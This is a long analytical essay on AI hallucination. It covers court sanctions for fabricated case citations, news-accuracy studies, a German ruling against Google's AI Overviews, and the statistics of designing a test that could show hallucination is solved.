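The best-known case in the database is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. A man had sued Avianca over a personal injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss his claim. His lawyers, from the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents.

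Their submission cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers who filed it stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also generated these copies, which contained more false citations.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and he punished them for citing the false cases, failing to check them and continuing to defend them.

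ChatGPT could fabricate the court opinion as easily as the citation, so the fake opinion seemed to confirm the fake citation. The lawyers would have discovered an ordinary wrong citation as soon as they tried to get a copy of the opinion.

Later penalties have mostly been mild. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found fines in about 19% of incidents. Most of the 51 fines in the United States were below $5,000, though a few exceeded $20,000. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a small risk of a fine may not outweigh the benefit of free help.

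### What goes wrong in court

The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in filings, according to Legal Reader. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Search and automatic checks should remove most citations of nonexistent cases but are less help with misdescriptions.

If invented cases become rare, the number of errors recorded in the database could fall faster than the number actually made, because the remaining errors will be harder for judges to notice. A legal scholar has already warned that the risks of using AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations (Keckley, 2026, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*).

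Some court cases involving AI errors or misuse don't involve hallucination. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, according to the Guardian's report as cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into the "most tear-jerking" statement possible. The fault lay mainly in the request. In a more typical case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

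### News questions

The largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

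The EBU found that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news in some significant way. Its press release, reprinted in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, says that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as hallucinated details or outdated information. Library Learning Space reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems. These are error rates per response, and none measures hallucination alone. For example, a missing attribution is a fault but not a false statement.

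Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If the journalists judged the same number of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%.

Journalists have an interest in how AI companies use their work, and the broadcasters were pressing regulators to act when they published these results. The tests were still closer to ordinary use than most benchmarks, because the assistants had to answer questions about current events and attribute what they found. The EBU found some improvement since the BBC's first round of tests earlier in 2025. It said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). Without later rounds using the same method, the study can't show how much the products of late 2026 have improved.

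### A publisher and Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher could see an AI Overview accusing it of fraud, according to the judgment LG München I (2026). Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. The overview for that search began with "yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and unexpected bills, linked the publisher to other companies, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

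The first source the overview listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher and was about a different business. None of the linked pages connected the two. Google's system had apparently combined complaints about separate companies, so the links were real but did not support the overview's claims. The same kind of error remained common on HalluHard when models had search.

The publisher complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later produced similar text. By the time of the ruling, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company. Evidently, either Google had corrected the error or a change in its system had removed it, but only for this publisher.

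On 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected a few of the publisher's requests and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. Google argued that it was only showing other people's information. The court said the overview counted as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that none of its sources made.

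Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew to check AI answers. The court accepted that users might be able to check but held that this didn't remove Google's liability. It added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The same objection applies to a general disclaimer under every answer.

The ruling was preliminary. The court treated the alleged links to other companies as false because the publisher denied them in a sworn statement and Google offered no good evidence to the contrary. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). If higher courts agree with the Munich court, companies that publish AI answers in Germany will have a stronger financial reason to prevent errors about identifiable people and businesses.

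### Reports by consultants

Businesses with staff to check their work have also published fabrications. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described a similar embarrassment at another large consulting firm, in a report about AI. The article also reports a warning from GPTZero that hallucinated citations were increasing. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, so it benefits from such warnings.

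These incidents count against the idea that business customers' demand for accuracy will solve the problem by itself. The consultants had a reputation to protect and clients paying for reliable work, but the false references still got through. Two reports can't show how common this is, especially since journalists are more likely to cover errors by famous firms.

### Why more recorded errors can come from better models

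The number of errors on record depends on much more than how often a model is wrong:

recorded errors = answers used × error rate × share that users miss × share that others detect and record

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people use | 1 million | 20 million |
| Error rate per answer | 5% | 0.5% |
| False answers | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that users miss | 20% | 50% |
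| Errors that get past users | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that others detect and record | 1% | 2% |
| Recorded errors | 100 | 1,000 |

If the error rate falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, the number of false answers doubles. If users also check answers less and other people get better at detecting errors, the number of recorded errors could rise tenfold.

Users can reasonably check less when errors become rarer. Suppose checking an answer takes $10 worth of a person's time, and an error she misses costs her $1,000. At an error rate of 5%, checking saves her $50 per answer on average, so it is worth doing. At 0.5% it saves only $5, so she stops. If her checks used to catch every error, she now misses five per thousand answers instead of none. She is still better off, because she loses an average of $5 per answer instead of spending $10 on checking, but a court that receives her filings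 sees more errors than before.

The error rate in academic references seems to be falling while the number of errors rises. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, fabricated 55% of the references in its literature reviews. Queen and Zou repeated the test in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026) and found that recent models, such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invent references, though some models still do. They class the original finding as "expired", which by their definition means that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Here, that would still allow a rate of up to 11%.

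Their work hasn't been peer reviewed, but the change is large and fits the results of tests with search. Fabricated references in published papers have still increased since 2023. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz suggests this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

Old and free models matter in court too. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database at Stanford, says that such people depend on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). A benchmark score for the best paid-for product is therefore a poor guide to the output they get.

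The number of false citations in a document also depends on how many citations the model writes. Princeton CITP reports that hallucination rates on legal questions haven't fallen consistently across OpenAI's GPT models, and that newer models cite more cases per document and less familiar ones. If a new model halves its error rate per citation but cites twice as many cases, each document contains as many false citations as before, and a clerk has twice as many citations to check.

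This conflicts with Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent fall. Both could be partly right, since people may have moved to tools that search legal databases while the models underneath improved less. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing colleagues punished, and judges may have stopped writing about mistakes that no longer surprise them. A falling count therefore does not prove that the error rate is falling either. But it is somewhat better evidence of a falling error rate than a rising count would be of a rising one, because growing use and better detection both push the count up. If the count keeps falling, something else must be improving enough to outweigh them.

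### How people's mistakes compare

Lawyers got citations wrong long before ChatGPT. Legal Reader attributes these errors to rushed deadlines, sloppy editing and misunderstood precedents. Academics also sometimes cite papers for claims that aren't in them. Charlotin's database can't show whether AI has made filings less accurate overall, because it leaves out the mistakes people make without AI.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. HalluHard's two annotators disagreed on 7.5% of their decisions. This suggests that even two careful readers would struggle to agree that a long report had no misdescribed sources, though the 7.5% is not a human error rate.

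People who misremember a case usually get the year or page wrong, and a reader can still find the case. To make up a case, with judges and quotations, a person has to act deliberately and risk their career. A language model can do it by accident, without effort or penalty, for thousands of users. Readers also take a detailed citation as a sign that the writer has seen the source, which was a fairly safe assumption when false citations took effort to produce.

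A product could therefore match a careful professional while still misdescribing some sources, but it would have to invent almost none. Queen and Zou's evidence suggests that the best recent models may already be close to inventing almost none when they write literature reviews. There is much less evidence that they misdescribe sources as rarely as a careful professional does.

### What real cases can show about a solved problem

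No benchmark would have included a question about the Munich publisher and a scam. Users ask countless questions like this about people and businesses that few others ask about, and the person harmed by the answer may never have used the product. If hallucination were substantially eliminated, such complaints should become rare, even with far more people asking questions.

If judges in 2031 were still finding hundreds of fabricated citations a year, mostly from products current at the time, it would be hard to call the problem solved, whatever the benchmark scores. At present, court records often don't show where an error came from. Several entries in Charlotin's database list the AI tool as "unidentified" or "implied", and even the label "ChatGPT" doesn't show which model was used or whether it used search. Courts also rule some time after the filings, so some 2031 decisions will concern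 answers from 2030 or earlier.

An empty database would be weaker evidence, because models could still be inventing cases. Courts could keep those cases out of the record by running every filing through a program that rejects them, such as the reference checker Charlotin has built.

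## What a decisive test would have to measure

A test that could settle the forecast has to count the false answers in a fair sample of all answers, not only those that ended up in court. But when errors are very rare, the test's own mistakes can easily outnumber the model's.

### A test for each meaning of "solved"

A single false answer can refute the claim that a system never makes a false statement, but no test can confirm it, because there are always inputs nobody has tried.

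If "solved" means that false statements are very rare in ordinary use, testers should collect real requests, submit them to the product as people normally use it, and count the responses that contain a major false statement. A reasonable pass mark is fewer than one such response in 1,000. At that rate, someone who asks ten questions a day would get a major falsehood about once every hundred days. The product would also have to answer at least 95% of the questions that a careful person with a search engine could answer. Both thresholds are proposals, not an existing standard.

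The closest published figure is from August 2025, when OpenAI reported that 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version contained a major false claim. The test used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and allowed browsing. That rate would have to fall by a factor of 48 to reach 0.1%, but only by a factor of about five to reach 1%, so a forecast depends heavily on which rate counts as solving the problem.

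To compare a product with careful professionals, testers should give both the same questions, sources and time, and hide from the graders who wrote which answer. The SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough human baseline for short questions. An extra person answered 1,000 of the questions and made 13 clear mistakes. Seven answers were incomplete and six contradicted the source cited. If the product and the professionals were both wrong 1.3% of the time, testers would need about 6,300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the product was at most half a percentage point worse. Getting that many answers from lawyers or doctors would be expensive.

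A test of warnings must measure both the error rate among answers without a warning and the share of right answers that carry one. Suppose the limits are 0.1% and 5%, which are again proposals, and a product gets 2,000 of 100,000 answers wrong. To pass, it would have to put a warning on about 95% of the wrong answers. The test should also include questions with no good answer. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark of such questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5's reasoning version abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have.

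### How many answers to check

If a product's error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. A tester who finds no errors in *n* answers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. If the tester finds a few errors, they need a larger sample to establish the same limit.

| Rate to rule out | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
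|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |

A test that requires 3,000 answers without an error would fail many good products. A product with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. With 20,000 answers, testers could allow up to 12 errors, and the same product would pass about 79% of the time.

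These figures assume independent answers. Three answers from one conversation can repeat the same mistake, so it is safer to count conversations rather than answers. Asking the same questions again doesn't help much. Jackson and colleagues ran Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and the scores hardly changed, but that doesn't show that a different 6,000 questions would give the same scores.

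### Graders that make more mistakes than the model

Checking 20,000 long answers by hand would take years of work, so testers usually have another model do the grading. Suppose 0.1% of answers are wrong, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 100 wrong ones and 999 right ones. About 91% of its flags are then false, and the measured error rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

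A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic even for short answers. In the check by Wei and colleagues, the automatic grader rejected 15 of about 960 correct answers, or 1.6%. Long answers are harder to grade. When OpenAI had people check the claims its grader had judged in the GPT-5 test, they agreed with the grader on only 75% of them. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to spot more real errors than the people did, so human labels are not a reliable standard for measuring very low error rates.

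The bias also changes direction as models improve. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overrates models that are less than 75% accurate and underrates more accurate ones. A perfect model would score 90%, so uncorrected scores make a nearly solved problem look worse than it is.

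Testers can correct for this if they know how often the grader is wrong. In terms of errors, the correction is

true error rate = (share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of right answers that the grader flags, and *s* is the share of wrong answers that it catches. In the example, (1.099% − 1%) ÷ (100% − 1%) gives the true error rate of 0.1%. But a small error in *f* changes the result a lot. If testers put *f* at 0.9%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.2%, and if they put it at 1.1%, it gives roughly zero. To measure *f* to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 correct answers. This would take more than 3,000 hours at the pace of HalluHard's annotators, who checked about twelve claims an hour.

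It takes less work for people to review only the answers that the grader flags, which in the example are 1,099 out of 100,000. This removes the false alarms but not the errors that the grader missed. If people check 3,000 unflagged answers and find no errors, up to 0.1% of the unflagged answers could still be wrong, which is as large as the limit.

Testers could instead plant errors and see how many the grader catches, but planted errors are too easy to find. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that scored 99.6% on errors that a model had made on request, and only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made by themselves. (The score combines misses and false alarms.)

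Testers also cannot safely assume that a grader will be as accurate on one model's answers as it was on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology exam questions, one grader scored 0.53 when it judged answers from a Qwen model but 0.18 when it judged answers from a Gemma model. In this subject, applying the same correction to both models could lead testers to conclude confidently that the better model was the worse one.

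Testers need natural errors from the product itself, and a product good enough to pass makes very few. To collect 100 errors at a rate of 0.1%, people would have to check about 100,000 answers. The best compromise is probably to use several automated graders from different developers and have people review everything that any of them flags. An error then goes unnoticed only if every grader misses it, although graders trained on similar text may well miss the same errors.

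### Mistakes in the answer key

Wei and colleagues rechecked 1,000 SimpleQA questions and found real faults in 28, the basis for OpenAI's estimate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and others had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

A later check at Google removed a much larger share. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) first cut the set to 1,218 questions, mainly by removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics. They then dropped 145 of those questions (12%), 101 because they were ambiguous or sources disagreed and 44 because sources gave numbers too far apart. The share is probably higher partly because they had preferred questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will usually be marked wrong if the answer key is mistaken.

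Haas and colleagues also added acceptable ranges for numbers. The original grading marked 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle as wrong because the answer key listed 2,111,578. These corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, with no change to the model. The researchers then discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

Labels are no more reliable when the test is faithfulness to a document. RAGTruth is a set of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised version that disagrees with the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucination. Most of the new labels concern generalisations that go beyond the source, or small slips in numbers and logic.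 Some of the new labels may be wrong. *LEMON* (2026), which used a model to label more answers in the same format, reports that the model's main error was flagging too much.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a workable way to clean up an answer key. Four models flag suspicious labels, people settle each case, and the ambiguous items go into a separate set. Testers should do this before they see any product's score. If they find more faulty questions afterwards, the people who rule on them shouldn't know which product gave which answer.

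### Which questions to ask

Benchmark designers usually choose questions that models get wrong. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was incorrect. This helps to rank models but is a poor measure of how often they err in ordinary use.

The companies hold the best record of what people ask, so an independent tester would need access to it or volunteers willing to share their own requests. Even with a fair sample, the average error rate can hide serious problems in one subject. Suppose 2% of requests are medical and the product gets 1% of them wrong. Those errors add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate, so the product could still meet an overall limit of 0.1%. It should therefore have to pass separately in medicine, law and each other high-stakes subject.

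Each language also needs its own sample, because a product could do well in English and badly in Bengali. Testing twenty languages would take at least 60,000 clean answers, 3,000 for each.

The questions also have to be new and private, because a product with search could otherwise find the published answer key. The close match between Artificial Analysis's public and private scores doesn't rule out this kind of leak, because the firm tests models without search.

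Long answers should fail if they contain any major false statement. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, where a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. The test should also include conversations with follow-up questions, since Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinate more in later turns as they build on earlier mistakes.

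Hostile prompts need a separate test. People trying to make a model fail don't choose prompts at random, so the 3 ÷ *n* rule doesn't apply to their prompts. Testers could offer a prize for a prompt that reliably produces a falsehood and report how long it takes someone to win it. A quick win would count against the claim that a product never hallucinates, but it would be weak evidence of how often the product hallucinates in ordinary use.

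### What to watch for by 2028 and 2031

Nobody is likely to run the full test soon, but weaker evidence should change the forecast in the meantime. The thresholds in this table are proposals, like the earlier ones. They are somewhat arbitrary, but easier to check than whether "it matters", the standard in Nicholas Carlini's question on Manifold.

| By the end of | Observation | Chance of a solution | Reason |
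|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A released product makes a major false statement in under 0.5% of responses to fresh, ordinary requests, with 95% coverage | Up | This would be about a tenfold fall from GPT-5's rate in 2025, and the same pace would reach 0.1% during 2031 |
| 2028 | Two testers without ties to the developer, using their own questions and graders, get rates within a factor of two of each other | Up | Separate tests are less likely to share the same faults |
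| 2028 | A product with search has under 3% of its claims marked as hallucinations on HalluHard or a similar test | Up | The best rate in early 2026 was 30%, mostly from misreported sources, which search does least to fix |
| 2028 | A developer's error rate falls by less than a fifth over three successive flagship models | Down | Progress may have reached a floor |
| 2028 | A leading company releases a flagship model with an Omniscience hallucination rate above 90% | Down | Developers would still be releasing models that guess, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol |
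| 2030 | The best independently measured rate in ordinary use is still above 1% of responses | Down | It would have to fall tenfold in a year |
| 2031 | Two independent testers find a rate below 0.1% with 95% coverage, in every major language and high-stakes subject | Settled: yes | This is the proposed pass mark |
| 2031 | At least two insurers cover professional work containing AI-written facts that nobody has checked, for no more than they charge for human work | Up | Insurers lose money if they underestimate the error rate |
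| 2031 | A national court system accepts filings from an approved AI tool without requiring a lawyer to check the citations | Up, slightly | Judges would be trusting the tool, but perhaps only because a program checks that each case exists |

Independent tests deserve the most weight. A low rate that a developer measures on its own undisclosed questions should hardly change the forecast, as the conflicting figures for Astra show. Insurers and courts will probably react late, and they may demand human checks for liability reasons even after the products are reliable. If they still refuse unchecked work in 2031, that is only weak evidence against a solution.

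An apparent floor in the error rate needs the most care to interpret. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, the measured error rate will level off near 1% even while the product keeps improving. A floor should lower the estimated chance that hallucination will be solved only after human reviewers confirm that most of the flagged answers are false.
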